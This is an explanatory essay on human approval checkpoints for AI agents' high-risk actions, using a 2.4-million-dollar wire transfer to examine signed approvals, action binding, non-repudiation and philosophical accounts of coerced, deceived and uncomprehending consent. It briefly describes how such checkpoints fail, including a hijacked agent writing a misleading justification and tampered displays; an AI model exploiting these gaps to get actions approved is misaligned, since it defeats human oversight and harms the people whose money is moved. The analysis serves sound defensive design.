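# Coerced and Uncomprehending Human Approval of Automated Actions, and What Authorization Checkpoints Cannot Guarantee

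## What is an approval checkpoint, and what is the approval supposed to do?

An approval checkpoint is a point where an automated system must wait for a designated person, the approver, to approve its next action. Checkpoints guard large bank payments, changes to medical treatment and the use of weapons. They have also become common for AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out by operating other software. An agent may hold the passwords it needs to pay an invoice or delete a database, and a checkpoint requires a person's approval before the agent does something that nobody can undo.

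The system receives an outward act from that person, such as a click, a code or a signature. This act is the formal approval. Engineers can make the record of it very hard to forge or alter. But a person can press the button under threat, or without understanding what it does, and the record will look the same as any other.

Someone has to decide which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one working arrangement, on a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. At the "assist" level, the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. At the default level, "approve", the agent works freely inside the user's own project but needs approval before it submits a job or changes anything outside the project. Reading logs never needs approval.

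### One payment, step by step

This section's example is a wire transfer of 2.4 million dollars, slightly adapted from *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a proposal for recording human approvals of what AI agents do. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Schrock, the sole author, works at a company called EMILIA Protocol.

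At 17:21:04 on 9 June 2026, an AI agent working for a company's treasury department proposes the transfer. It writes the proposal as a structured record that lists the type of action, the amount, the currency, the receiving account, the agent's own identity and the company rule that applies. The rule requires two approvals for wires above 100,000 dollars. The agent can't give either approval, because whoever proposes an action may not approve it. The first approver is the company's controller, the senior employee in charge of its accounts, and the second is a colleague.

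One second later, the approval service issues a request, which stays open for fifteen minutes. A screen on the controller's device shows the structured record as readable text. Schrock requires this text to be generated from the record, since a separately written description could differ from what the bank will execute. The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters, for instance that the amount exceeds its limit and the beneficiary is new. The screen must label this reason as the agent's unverified claim, because an attacker who has hijacked the agent could have written it.

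The controller can now approve the request, refuse it or let the fifteen minutes run out. A refusal is as final as an approval. If she approves, she authenticates herself with a fingerprint or a PIN, which unlocks a key on her device that signs the request. In Schrock's example, the signature is timestamped 17:24:40, just over three and a half minutes after the request.

The relying party, meaning whoever acts on the approval (here, the bank), then verifies it. The bank's payment system checks that the signatures come from two different people whom the company has entitled to approve, that neither of them proposed the transfer, that both signed this exact transfer, and that the fifteen minutes have not passed. One valid signature is not enough. If the bank cannot complete a required check, for example because it cannot reach the list of cancelled keys, it must not treat the check as passed.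 If every check passes, the bank runs the transfer and rejects any attempt to reuse the approvals. The example's record closes at 17:25:02.

Engineers can specify and test all of this except the controller's decision, and the bank doesn't check how she reached it.

Schrock describes a weaker kind of deployment that collects signatures but runs the action regardless, keeping the signed record only for a later audit. Such a system logs approvals, but it is not a checkpoint because it cannot hold the action back.

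### Three jobs for one click

Approval serves a different purpose for a shopper confirming a purchase, a financial controller releasing a wire transfer and a doctor accepting a computer's suggested dose, even though all three may press the same kind of button.

The shopper consents for herself, because the money is hers and she has the right not to spend it. The literature on informed consent, which developed around patients and research participants, fits this case best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent in those settings as consent from someone who has the capacity to decide, has enough information and acts voluntarily. The fit is imperfect, because in most commercial dealings the law does not require a seller to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer understood it. Someone who has sold a car also cannot take the consent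 back, whereas a patient can usually withdraw from an invasive treatment after agreeing to it. One possible conclusion is that consent serves different purposes in medicine and in the marketplace, but Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that the same basic conditions apply in both.

The controller authorizes on behalf of a company, which has given her the power to exercise some of its rights over its money. Her approval can fail in a way the shopper's cannot, because she might act freely and understand everything but still lack the authority. Schrock's draft addresses this with a rule that limits a delegate's power to what both the delegation and the delegator's own authority allow. The relevant literature is the law of agency, company law, and the accounting rules that divide sensitive tasks between employees.

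Research ethics has had to separate this job from the first. Some medical trials assign whole schools or hospital wards, rather than individual people, to one treatment or another. For these trials, the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) recommends that researchers get permission from whoever has legitimate authority over the organization if the trial could substantially affect its interests. It adds that this permission does not replace the informed consent of the people inside the organization, so a head teacher who enters her school in a trial has not consented on behalf of its teachers.

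The doctor oversees on behalf of somebody else, as does a military officer who must approve a strike proposed by a machine. Their approval is meant to ensure that a competent person checks the action and answers for it. The relevant literature is on meaningful human control, the requirement that people direct what an automated system does and answer for it, rather than merely being present. The patient's consent to treatment is a separate matter, which the doctor's approval cannot supply, and the people under the strike have not consented to anything. A parent can usually consent to medical care for a toddler, but only because the toddler cannot yet exercise that right.

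In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts and reject the idea that having a person nominally "in the loop" amounts to oversight. On their account, the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. This standard differs from the one for consent. A shopper's consent is valid even if she spends her money foolishly, but a doctor who accepts a foolish dose has failed at the job, even if she did so freely and knowingly.

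One approval can do more than one of these jobs. The controller acts for the company, but the company probably wants two approvers partly for oversight, to catch the agent's mistakes. Ideas from the ethics of consent therefore apply to her only with some adjustment, but they are still the best place to start because they explain what giving approval changes.

### Consent as a waiver

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with the example of a borrowed car. Taking a neighbour's car without asking wrongs the neighbour, who has a right that others leave it alone. If the neighbour says yes, taking the car no longer wrongs them in that way. Philosophers say that the neighbour has waived a claim, which is a right that one person holds against another. Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), remarks on how strange it is that a mere nod can remove a barrier to what other people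 may do.

Millum and Bromwich define valid consent by its effect. Under their definition, an act is valid consent to something if and only if the person waives her right against that thing by performing the act. This defines successful consent without specifying the conditions under which the waiver succeeds. It also means that a person can say all the right words and still fail to give valid consent.

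A waiver is usually narrow. As Millum and Bromwich point out, a patient who agrees to a blood test has not allowed anyone else to put a needle in her arm, or the doctor to hug her. Similarly, approving a wire to one account does not permit the bank to pay another account or to pay the same one twice.

A waiver also removes only one objection to an act. Renzo notes that taking the car might still be wrong overall if the trip hardly matters and the owner's family will be left without transport. Likewise, the company can release the bank from its duty to leave the 2.4 million dollars alone, but the payment may still be wrong for another reason, such as breaching sanctions or cheating the company's creditors.

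Before anyone approves a transfer, the company has a claim against the bank that its money stay put. The two approvals are supposed to waive that claim for one transfer. If they don't, the bank has moved the money without permission, even though it has two good signatures on record.

### Formal approval and valid consent

A waiver needs more than the outward act. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, list five conditions for valid consent that they describe as widely agreed: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and a token of consent. The token is the word, nod or signature by which a person expresses consent. A formal approval is a machine-readable token, so it meets the fifth condition but does not show that the other four are met.

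Philosophers disagree about whether consent must be communicated. On what Renzo calls the mental state view, a person consents by inwardly waiving the claim, and the click only informs others that this has happened. On the behavioural view, a person consents only by also communicating the waiver, or at least trying to. The dispute makes less difference to checkpoints than one might expect, because both views require the right state of mind and so a click alone is not enough on either.

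In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp separated "autonomous authorization", in which a person actually authorizes something, from "effective consent", which satisfies an institution's rules. Weijer, Goldstein and Taljaard (2017), in *TwiC or treat?*, stress that either can be present without the other. Their example is a trial design in which patients agree in advance to random selection and to the use of their records in future studies. Defenders of the design said that these patients had consented to every aspect of their participation. Weijer and colleagues reply that patients in the comparison group had agreed to each part but had not authorized the particular trial, because nobody had told them what it was for.

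A checkpoint can also block an action that a person has authorized. Suppose the controller understands the wire transfer and wants it to go ahead, but her device has broken, so she tells the bank by telephone. She may well have authorized the transfer, but the payment system will reject it because there is no signature.

A further question is whether the relying party was justified in acting on the answer it received. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in a case that Millum and Bromwich discuss, imagine someone who asks to borrow a lawn blower. The owner hears "lawn mower" and says yes. She would never have lent the blower, yet the borrower does nothing wrong by taking it. Miller and Wertheimer conclude that the important moral question is whether the borrower was justified, and that it matters less whether we call the owner's answer consent. Millum and Bromwich agree that the borrower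 did nothing wrong, but they dispute that conclusion. They argue that if the borrower had asked to keep the blower for good, the owner would have cause to ask for it back, which she would not have if her consent had been valid.

That seems right, and it matters for payments. A bank that receives two sound signatures and has no reason for suspicion may be blameless when it pays, but that does not mean that the company waived its claim or that the recipient may keep the money.

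### Coerced, deceived and non-comprehending approvals

Three variants of the wire transfer show how someone can formally approve an action without validly consenting to it. In each, the screen is accurate, the controller uses her own device and fingerprint, and the bank finds nothing wrong.

In the first case, a man telephones the controller while the request is open. He says he is outside her daughter's school, describes what the girl is wearing, and demands that the controller approve the transfer within five minutes. She fully understands the request and approves it. This is a coerced approval, meaning a formal approval that a person gives because of a threat or other illegitimate pressure. The threat comes from an outsider, and neither the bank nor the agent is involved.

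In the second, a fraudster posing as one of the company's suppliers sent new bank details a week earlier. The accounts department updated its files, and the agent is now paying a genuine invoice to the fraudster's account. The controller reads the amount and account number correctly, and approves because she believes the account belongs to the supplier. This is a deceived approval, meaning that someone obtained it by making the approver believe something false.

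In the third case, nobody threatens or lies to the controller. The request is for a deposit on a building, but the screen identifies the receiving account by a long number, and she mistakes the deposit for the quarterly tax payment, which is due that week and is about the same size. This is a non-comprehending approval, a formal approval by someone who does not understand what she is approving.

The controller is mistaken in both of the last two cases. Bromwich and Millum, in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, argue for distinguishing them because consent has one requirement about what others disclose and another about what the consenting person understands. The remedies also differ. A clearer screen might have prevented the controller's tax mistake, but it would have done little against the fraudster, whose lie was already in the company's files when the agent drew up the request.

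Adding a second approver helps more in some cases than in others. The man outside the school must now coerce two people instead of one. A colleague who happens to know about the building may catch the tax mistake. But the false bank details will mislead both approvers with no extra effort from the fraudster, because both rely on the same files.

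## What does a cryptographically signed approval prove?

The bank in the wire-transfer example never meets the controller and must decide from a file whether to send 2.4 million dollars. Cryptography lets the bank establish that a particular key signed this exact transfer and that nobody has altered the record since, but not that the controller understood the transfer or approved it freely.

### Tying a signature to one transfer

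The agent's proposal is a short text file, and the approval service first computes its hash, a string whose length is fixed however long the file is. Schrock uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one digit of the amount gives a completely different one. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, which lets the hash stand in for the whole transfer.

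Two programs may write the same transfer differently, for instance with the currency before the amount, which would give the two versions different hashes. Software therefore rewrites the record in one standard form before hashing it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) points out that without a standard form it can also be unclear what somebody authorized. For example, if a record contains two amounts, the controller's screen might show one while the bank's software pays the other. Schrock requires software to reject any record that repeats a field.

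The controller's device holds a private key, a secret number used for signing. The bank has the matching public key, which the company registered under her name. The device combines the private key with a hash to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced this signature for this hash, but cannot use the public key to make new signatures.

The device signs a hash of the whole approval request. The request contains the transfer's hash, the exact version of the company's rule, the controller's identifier, the bank's address and the expiry time. If an attacker later changes the receiving account, the transfer's hash changes, the signature no longer matches, and the bank refuses to pay. Tying a signature to one exact action is called action binding.

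Action binding doesn't stop someone from sending the bank the same signed approval twice. To help prevent this, each request also contains a nonce, a random number used only once. Schrock requires at least 128 random bits, so two requests will practically never share a nonce. The nonce prevents reuse only if the bank also keeps a list of approvals it has already used. A company with two payment systems that keep separate lists could still pay twice, and Schrock acknowledges that a signed record alone cannot rule this out.

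The controller and her colleague receive different nonces, but their requests share another random number, which the bank or a service it trusts issues for this attempt. Without it, someone could combine the controller's signature from an attempt her colleague refused with the colleague's signature from a different attempt and present the pair as a joint approval.

Schrock recommends keeping the private key in secure hardware, such as a chip in the controller's phone, and using it through WebAuthn. WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys, which let people log in without a password. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) explains that a WebAuthn device includes two flags in the data it signs. One records that somebody was present at the device, and the other records that the device verified the user, for instance by a fingerprint or PIN. Schrock requires the verification flag for this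 kind of key. The device checks the fingerprint or PIN itself, so the bank receives the flag but never the fingerprint or PIN.

The bank's software enforces the two-approver rule by comparing the identifiers on the two signatures with each other and with the agent's. Only the company's procedures can ensure that the identifiers belong to two different people. An employee who has registered twice can satisfy the rule alone.

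Schrock reports computer-checked proofs for parts of this design. They show that, within a model of the protocol, nobody can reuse an approval, approve their own proposal or complete a transfer with too few signatures. The proofs do not cover hacked computers or approvers who collude.

### Dynamic linking and AP2

European payment rules have required a simpler form of action binding, called dynamic linking, since September 2019. When a customer pays online, her bank must usually show her the amount and the payee and generate an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. This prevents a criminal from using a code for a 50-euro payment to a bookshop to send 500 euros to someone else. Dynamic linking doesn't help a customer who believes that a fraudster's account belongs to her builder, because her code correctly links the payment to the fraudster's account.

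The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, applies action binding to purchases by AI agents. In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the user approves a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. She reviews it on a "trusted surface", software that displays the mandate and collects her consent.

A user who is present for the purchase signs a closed mandate, which covers one exact transaction. The specification's example is the purchase of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for 150 dollars. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an open mandate, which sets limits on the purchase and identifies the agent's key so that no other agent can use the mandate. In one example, the agent has an hour to buy limited-edition gold sneakers from a named shop.

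When the agent finds the sneakers, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both mandates to the verifier, such as the shop. The verifier checks that the purchase is within the user's limits. If the open mandate contains a kind of limit that the verifier's software doesn't recognize, the check must fail. The verifier then returns a signed receipt, and the agent reduces its remaining authority accordingly, often to nothing.

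With an open mandate, the user signs only the limits and may not see the final purchase before it happens. Her signature is therefore weaker evidence of intent than the controller's signature on a single transfer.

AP2 also relies on somebody other than the verifier to obtain the user's consent, so the verifier can check the signature on a mandate but not whether the user consented. It has to trust either the organization that issued the user's digital credential or the company that provides the agent, depending on the arrangement. The trusted party is supposed to ensure that the software creates a mandate only after the user has consented.

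### From a valid signature to a free and informed choice

Suppose the bank has verified the controller's signature. It can conclude that she freely and knowingly approved the transfer only if all of the following are true:

| What must be true | What supports it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Her registered key signed this transfer | Mathematics | Someone breaks the signature scheme |
| The key was on her own device | Secure hardware | Malware copies a key from ordinary storage |
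| She was the person using the device | The fingerprint or PIN check, and the company's register of keys | A colleague knows her PIN |
| The screen showed this transfer | Sound display software | Hacked software shows a different payee |
| She read the screen | Nothing in the record | She approves out of habit |
| She understood what she read | Nothing in the record | She mistakes a deposit for a tax payment |
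| She chose freely | Nothing in the record | A man threatens her daughter |

A failure in any row defeats the conclusion, however secure the other rows are. Longer keys strengthen only the first.

Hardware's protection depends on how the company has set up its keys. Schrock also permits keys in ordinary software, but requires a note that they provide less assurance. In some older systems, the operator of the approval service signs on the approver's behalf after she logs in. The operator could fabricate her approval, so Schrock requires a label on these records and discourages companies from building new systems that work this way.

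The company must also register the right key under the right name. An operator with sole control of the register can't forge the controller's signature, but it can register its own key under her name, and approvals signed with that key would pass as hers. Schrock proposes that the company sign the register, or that a company administrator or existing approvers vouch for each new entry. The draft doesn't cover how to prove that an identifier belongs to a particular person.

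Schrock considers the display the most serious risk, because the controller may sign one transfer while her screen shows another. In an earlier revision of the draft, Schrock claimed that the signed record proved the screen had shown the transfer faithfully. Schrock withdrew the claim after Arun Thallapelly, who was working on a related proposal, pointed out that nobody could verify it afterwards unless the evidence also covered the displayed text.

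The current draft lets a bank require such evidence, for example a hash of the displayed text inside the signed request. The hash shows which text belongs to the transfer, but hacked software could still display something else. For the largest payments, the draft therefore requires a second display that the operator of the approval service does not control, such as a message from the bank to the controller's phone. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its signers put valid signatures on a transaction that they could not properly read.

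Even a perfect display does not settle the last three rows of the table, because the controller may not look at it, may misread it, or may have someone on the phone telling her what to press.

### Why a better signature would not help

The controller might approve the wire transfer freely, or she might approve it because of the man outside her daughter's school. In both cases she uses the same device, finger and key to sign the same request at the same time.

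The device computes the signature from the private key and the request, not from her reasons for approving. Some signature schemes also use a random number, so two signatures on the same request differ, but that number doesn't depend on her reasons either. The verification flag is also the same whether or not she is afraid, because her fingerprint matches either way.

Under the bank's rule, the data it receives determines whether it pays or refuses. If the data is the same in both versions, the decision must be the same too, so any rule that blocks the coerced approval also blocks the free one. This holds for every possible rule, including one that uses unbreakable cryptography or a very capable AI model.

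The argument can also be put in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule,

odds of coercion after seeing *D* = odds before × P(*D* | coerced) / P(*D* | free).

If a coerced approver and a free one are equally likely to produce *D*, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the bank believes that one in 100,000 approvals by genuine approvers is coerced. A valid signature makes forgery much less likely, but it gives the bank no reason to change that estimate.

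The signature also doesn't show whether the controller understood what she approved. She may know that the payment is a deposit on a building, or she may think it is the quarterly tax payment. If she signs the same request with the same key, the bank receives the same data in either case.

An attentive approval and an inattentive one are unlikely to leave exactly the same data, because the record includes the times of the request and the signature, and someone who isn't paying attention may approve faster. Schrock recommends that companies watch for near-instant approvals and for checkpoints where nobody ever refuses a request. A two-second approval of a 2.4-million-dollar transfer would be good evidence that the controller hadn't read it.

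The time a controller takes to approve a request probably helps more with detecting inattention than coercion. An inattentive controller has no particular reason to imitate a careful one, but someone coercing a controller wants everything to look normal. If he knows that the bank is suspicious of fast approvals, he can tell her to wait three minutes. A slow approval doesn't prove much about attention either, since she might have spent the three minutes doing something else.

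Adding information to the record helps only if that information varies with the approver's state. A box labelled "I am acting freely" doesn't help, because a coercer can order the approver to tick it. A second signature doesn't help either if the coercer threatens both approvers, because their signatures will look the same as those of two willing approvers.

More sophisticated cryptography has the same limitation. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose proofs that an agent's request satisfies a policy in a particular context, which could include the level of risk or the state of the session, without revealing the private details. In principle, a similar scheme for human approvers could include whether the approver is under threat. But the proof can't detect a threat, so someone would first have to discover it and report it truthfully.

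To detect coercion, the bank needs a signal that differs between a free approver and a coerced one, and that the coercer cannot control. A duress code, which seems to work normally but secretly raises an alarm, is an attempt to provide one. To test understanding, the bank could ask a question that the controller could answer only if she knew what the payment was for. A signal could also come from outside the record, for example from a colleague who notices that she is crying. The argument above doesn't rule out any of these signals, because it applies only to rules that use the signed data alone.

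### What designers concede

Schrock accepts most of these limits. According to the draft, a valid record does not prove that the approver understood the action or legally consented to it, or that the action was lawful or safe. Schrock also concedes that separating duties between people does not defeat "a coerced approver", and the draft forbids implementers from claiming that the protocol makes such abuses impossible.

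Schrock argues that signed records make abuses attributable, which makes insider fraud riskier. That is plausible for a dishonest employee, who has to sign for the theft in their own name. It works badly for coercion, because the record attributes the transfer to the controller, who is the victim, and contains no trace of the man who threatened her.

Ganesan's threat model excludes human approvers who knowingly approve harmful actions. That exclusion also covers a controller who understands the transfer but approves it under coercion, even though she is not a corrupt insider. The design, which has not yet been built, limits approval requests to actions the user has listed in advance, but Ganesan acknowledges that only studies of real users could show whether people review the requests carefully.

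Non-repudiation means that a person cannot credibly deny having authorized something. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources on how AI agents get permission to act, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two senses of the term. Key-holder non-repudiation means proof that the holder of a particular key made a signature, which they regard as reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also require proof that the person understood and intended the specific result, which they call an open problem.

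They call the difference between the two the "intent gap", and write that it "cannot be solved by more cryptography". In their view, the gap is especially wide when a person approves a general goal and a chain of agents then decides on the individual actions. For example, a user might sign a request to book a cheap flight, and an agent further down the chain might charge $847 to her card. Her signature doesn't show that she intended that charge.

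Surapani and colleagues suggest two ways to close the gap. One is to ask the person again before each consequential action. This would solve the problem with the flight, because the user would see the 847 dollar price before her card was charged. But her confirmation would be another signed approval, and she could give it under coercion or without reading the screen.

Another approach is to prove formally that the final action must fall within the original instruction. Such a proof would constrain the agents, but it couldn't show that the user gave the instruction freely or understood how much it allowed.

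### The dispute over "non-repudiation"

In *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, McCullagh and Caelli (2000) objected that lawyers and cryptographers used "non-repudiation" to mean incompatible things. In law, people had always been able to repudiate a signature by saying that it was forged, or that it was genuine but obtained by fraud or undue influence. In cryptography, the term had come to mean that the signer could not deny the signature afterwards.

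When someone claims that an ink signature is forged, the party relying on it must prove that it is genuine. McCullagh and Caelli argued that the technical meaning of non-repudiation either shifted this burden to the supposed signer or removed the right to dispute the signature. They found the same shift in a United Nations model law on electronic commerce, and noted that an expert group advising the Australian government had rejected it.

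They thought this unfair because checking a digital signature shows only that someone used a particular private key. A malicious program could copy the key from its owner's computer, send it to a criminal and then delete itself. The owner would have no way to prove what had happened.

Some of the technical claims went well beyond ruling out forgery. McCullagh and Caelli quote a draft international standard that listed several non-repudiation services, including one for "knowledge", which was meant to prove that the recipient of a message had recognized its content. A signature can't prove this if the recipient could have sent the same signed reply without recognizing the content.

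The designers of digital certificates, the files that link a public key to a name, reserved a single bit for non-repudiation. McCullagh and Caelli doubted that one bit could settle whether a signature can be repudiated. Twelve years later, Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a commentary in a Canadian legal magazine, still criticized the idea and blamed the term on some engineers and on the marketing staff of companies that sell electronic signatures.

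McCullagh and Caelli proposed that people sign only on trusted computing systems, whose hardware and software independent experts had evaluated. They compared this to having a witness watch someone sign a paper document. A trusted system would make it much harder to steal a key or swap the document being signed. But it addresses only forgery among their grounds for repudiation, and not fraud or undue influence, whereas a human witness might notice that the signer looked frightened.

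*Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (Schneier, 2000), an essay in the monthly security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, criticizes the comparison between digital and handwritten signatures. Schneier had digitally signed thousands of documents without doing the signing calculation himself, because his computer did it. The signature shows what the computer signed, but the mathematics "cannot bridge the gap between me and my computer".

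In a reply on a cryptography mailing list two days later, Wayner (2000) agreed that Schneier had identified real problems but thought the conclusion threw "the baby out with the bathwater".

Ink signatures have some of the same weaknesses. People sign paper contracts without reading them, and sometimes under threat, yet these still count as signatures. Hardware has also narrowed Schneier's gap since 2000. A secure chip can now keep the key out of reach of most malicious software and require a fingerprint before each use. But the display remains a weak point, and the chip does not ensure that the person read the screen or chose freely.

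Wayner's point matters because many organizations lack even the evidence that signatures can provide. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment where the agents ran. A signed approval links one exact action to one registered key. Nobody can alter it unnoticed, and the bank can refuse to accept it twice. An auditor can check the signature years later, even if the approval service has shut down.

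Schrock's draft now makes roughly this claim. A recent revision replaced its references to legal non-repudiation with narrower terms such as attribution and evidence of tampering. If the controller later tells a court about the man outside the school, the record can show that her key signed the transfer at 17:24:40, but the court will need other evidence to decide whether he threatened her.

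## When does pressure make an approval invalid?

Suppose the court finds that the man outside the school did threaten the controller's daughter. That doesn't settle whether her approval was valid, because people often give valid approvals under pressure. For example, a customer who pays an overdue invoice because the supplier threatens to stop deliveries has still validly approved the payment. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of pressure make consent invalid, and they disagree most about situations like the controller's, in which one person makes the threat and somebody else, here the bank, receives the approval.

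### Nozick's conditions

Hobbes, Locke and Kant wrote about coercion mainly as a power that states need in order to enforce the law. The modern debate starts with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who asked what has to be true for one person to coerce another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a slightly simplified version of his answer. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

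1. P wants to stop Q from choosing A.
2. P sends Q a message.
3. According to the message, P will respond to A in a way that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A.
4. Q finds the message credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make P less likely to respond in that way.

In the wire-transfer case, P is the man, Q is the controller, and A is withholding her approval. He telephones to stop her from withholding it, and she understands that he will hurt her daughter if she refuses. His description of the girl's clothes makes the threat credible. She approves to keep her daughter safe, so all six conditions hold.

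If she had already decided to approve the transfer and the call made no difference, the conditions would not all hold, and the man would have threatened her without coercing her. If she had refused, he would only have attempted coercion. But he can coerce her even if he is bluffing from another city, because the conditions require only that she find the threat credible.

Nozick's conditions leave out physical force. If the man had broken into her office and pushed her finger onto the sensor, he would not have coerced her in Nozick's sense, because she would not have chosen anything. Some philosophers count force as coercion too. The dispute hardly matters for consent, since a person has not consented if someone else moves her finger.

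### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most philosophers think that threats can coerce and offers cannot, but the two have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, we need a baseline, meaning how things would go for the recipient without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if turning it down leaves her worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise.

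Without the telephone call, the controller could have refused the transfer and her daughter would have come home safely. Now her daughter will be hurt if the controller refuses, so the man has made a threat. If he had instead promised the controller 50,000 dollars for approving, that would have been an offer, although a corrupt one, because refusing would have left her no worse off than if he had never called.

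Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what people are entitled to. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person, and calling it a threat seems right. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, which makes the proposal a threat.

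Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline throughout. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it meets two conditions:

- The proposer indicates that a refusal will leave her worse off than she ought to be, which often means that he will violate her rights.
- She has no reasonable choice except to give in.

The man's call meets both conditions. The controller should be able to refuse a payment without anyone hurting her child, and she can't reasonably be expected to protect the company's money when her child would be hurt for it. The second condition depends on what the coercer demands as well as what he threatens. Wertheimer thought that someone threatened with a beating might have no choice but to sign a contract, but would still have a choice about committing murder.

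Harry Frankfurt (1973) set a much stricter test for coercion. He held that a coercive threat makes the victim want to escape the penalty so badly that he will comply whether or not he thinks it reasonable. Frankfurt wanted coercion to remove moral responsibility, so he required it to overpower the will. If the controller stays calm, weighs the money against her daughter's safety, and would have refused had she judged that to be right, then on Frankfurt's account the man did not coerce her. Few other philosophers accept this requirement, and it would be a poor test for consent, because a victim's calm should not give a robber a right to the money.

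### Does coercion have to be wrongful?

Wertheimer's account is moralized, because we must decide what someone was entitled to before we can decide whether she was coerced. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, gives two cases that support using such moral judgments. In the first, a customer tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that he will stop coming unless she lets him into the VIP area. Losing him would cost the club 1,000 dollars in profit, so she lets him in. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount, and she again lets him in. She has as much to lose and chooses just as voluntarily in both cases, but her consent is valid only in the first, because the customer may take his business elsewhere but may not slander her.

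The main alternative is to define coercion by the pressure it creates. Joel Feinberg took this approach in 1986, judging the pressure by how frightening or unwelcome the victim finds the threat. Two awkward results are that a very tempting offer could be coercive, and that someone terrified of being patted on the back could be coerced by the threat of a pat.

Moralized accounts, which define coercion as wrongful, have their own problem. An officer who threatens force to make a suspect come to the station seems to be coercing him, even if the arrest is entirely proper, but these accounts imply that no coercion took place. It can also be obvious that someone is using coercion long before anyone has worked out who is in the right.

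For consent, much of this dispute is about the word "coercion". *Consent Under Pressure* (Millum, 2013) allows that coercion can be legitimate, and holds that a threat makes consent invalid only if it is both illegitimate and controlling, meaning strong enough that we could not reasonably expect the person to resist. Moral judgment is still needed to decide whether the threat is illegitimate. A bank therefore could not determine whether an approval was valid even from a perfect measurement of the approver's fear, because the nightclub owner could be equally afraid of the boycott and the slander.

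Dougherty doubts that a threat needs to be strong to invalidate consent. Suppose the man had threatened only to scratch the controller's car. Millum would expect her to resist, so her approval would be valid, and the company could blame her for giving it. Dougherty agrees that a weak threat is a poor excuse for doing wrong, but sees no reason to apply the same standard to consent. For Dougherty, her consent is invalid if she gave it because of a threat that nobody had a right to make. This view seems more plausible here. The company may have good reason to discipline a controller who gave up 2.4 million dollars to protect her car from a scratch, but the man is not entitled to the money just because she was easy to frighten.

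### Bosses, ultimatums, bribes and poverty

A manager who threatens to fire the controller unless she handles approval requests faster probably doesn't coerce her approvals. Employers may usually dismiss people who work too slowly, and the threat doesn't pressure her to approve rather than refuse, since she can refuse a request as quickly as she can approve it. If the pace leaves her no time to read the requests, her approvals may still be invalid, but the reason would be her lack of understanding rather than coercion.

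It would be worse if the manager threatened to dismiss her for refusing this particular transfer. The company gave that decision to her, partly so that no single manager could push a payment through. He has no authority to make the decision for her, even if he may dismiss her on other grounds. Losing a job is also serious enough that many people couldn't reasonably be expected to resist the threat, so on Millum's test her approval is invalid.

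Some ultimatums put people under great pressure and still leave their consent valid. In an example of Millum's, Flora tells her boyfriend Ivan to start paying rent or she will leave him. Losing her might be much worse for him than if she broke his nose, which she has no right to do. But she has a right to end the relationship, so his consent to pay is valid and she may keep the rent.

A threat can be illegitimate even when the threatened act is legitimate, and blackmail is the usual example. Someone who knows about the controller's affair may be free to tell her husband, but he may not threaten to do so to make her approve a payment. Stephen White, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that conditional threats make the victim responsible for whether the threatened thing happens. Putting that burden on her is often unfair, even if the blackmailer would have done nothing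 wrong by telling the husband.

An enormous bribe gives the controller a strong reason to approve the transfer, but refusing it leaves her no worse off, so on Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts nobody has coerced her. Bioethicists worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that a person can no longer think properly about the risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on informed consent notes that philosophers who have examined the idea tend to think this happens less often than the worry assumes. A controller who takes a bribe usually understands what she is doing. Her approval is defective mainly because she has betrayed the company, which never authorized her to trade its money for a bribe, rather than because she lacked freedom.

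Suppose a man with no savings needs medicine today. His AI agent finds a loan at a very high interest rate, and he approves it because he has no other way to pay. Serena Olsaretti would call his choice involuntary, since she defines an involuntary choice as one that someone makes because there is no acceptable alternative.

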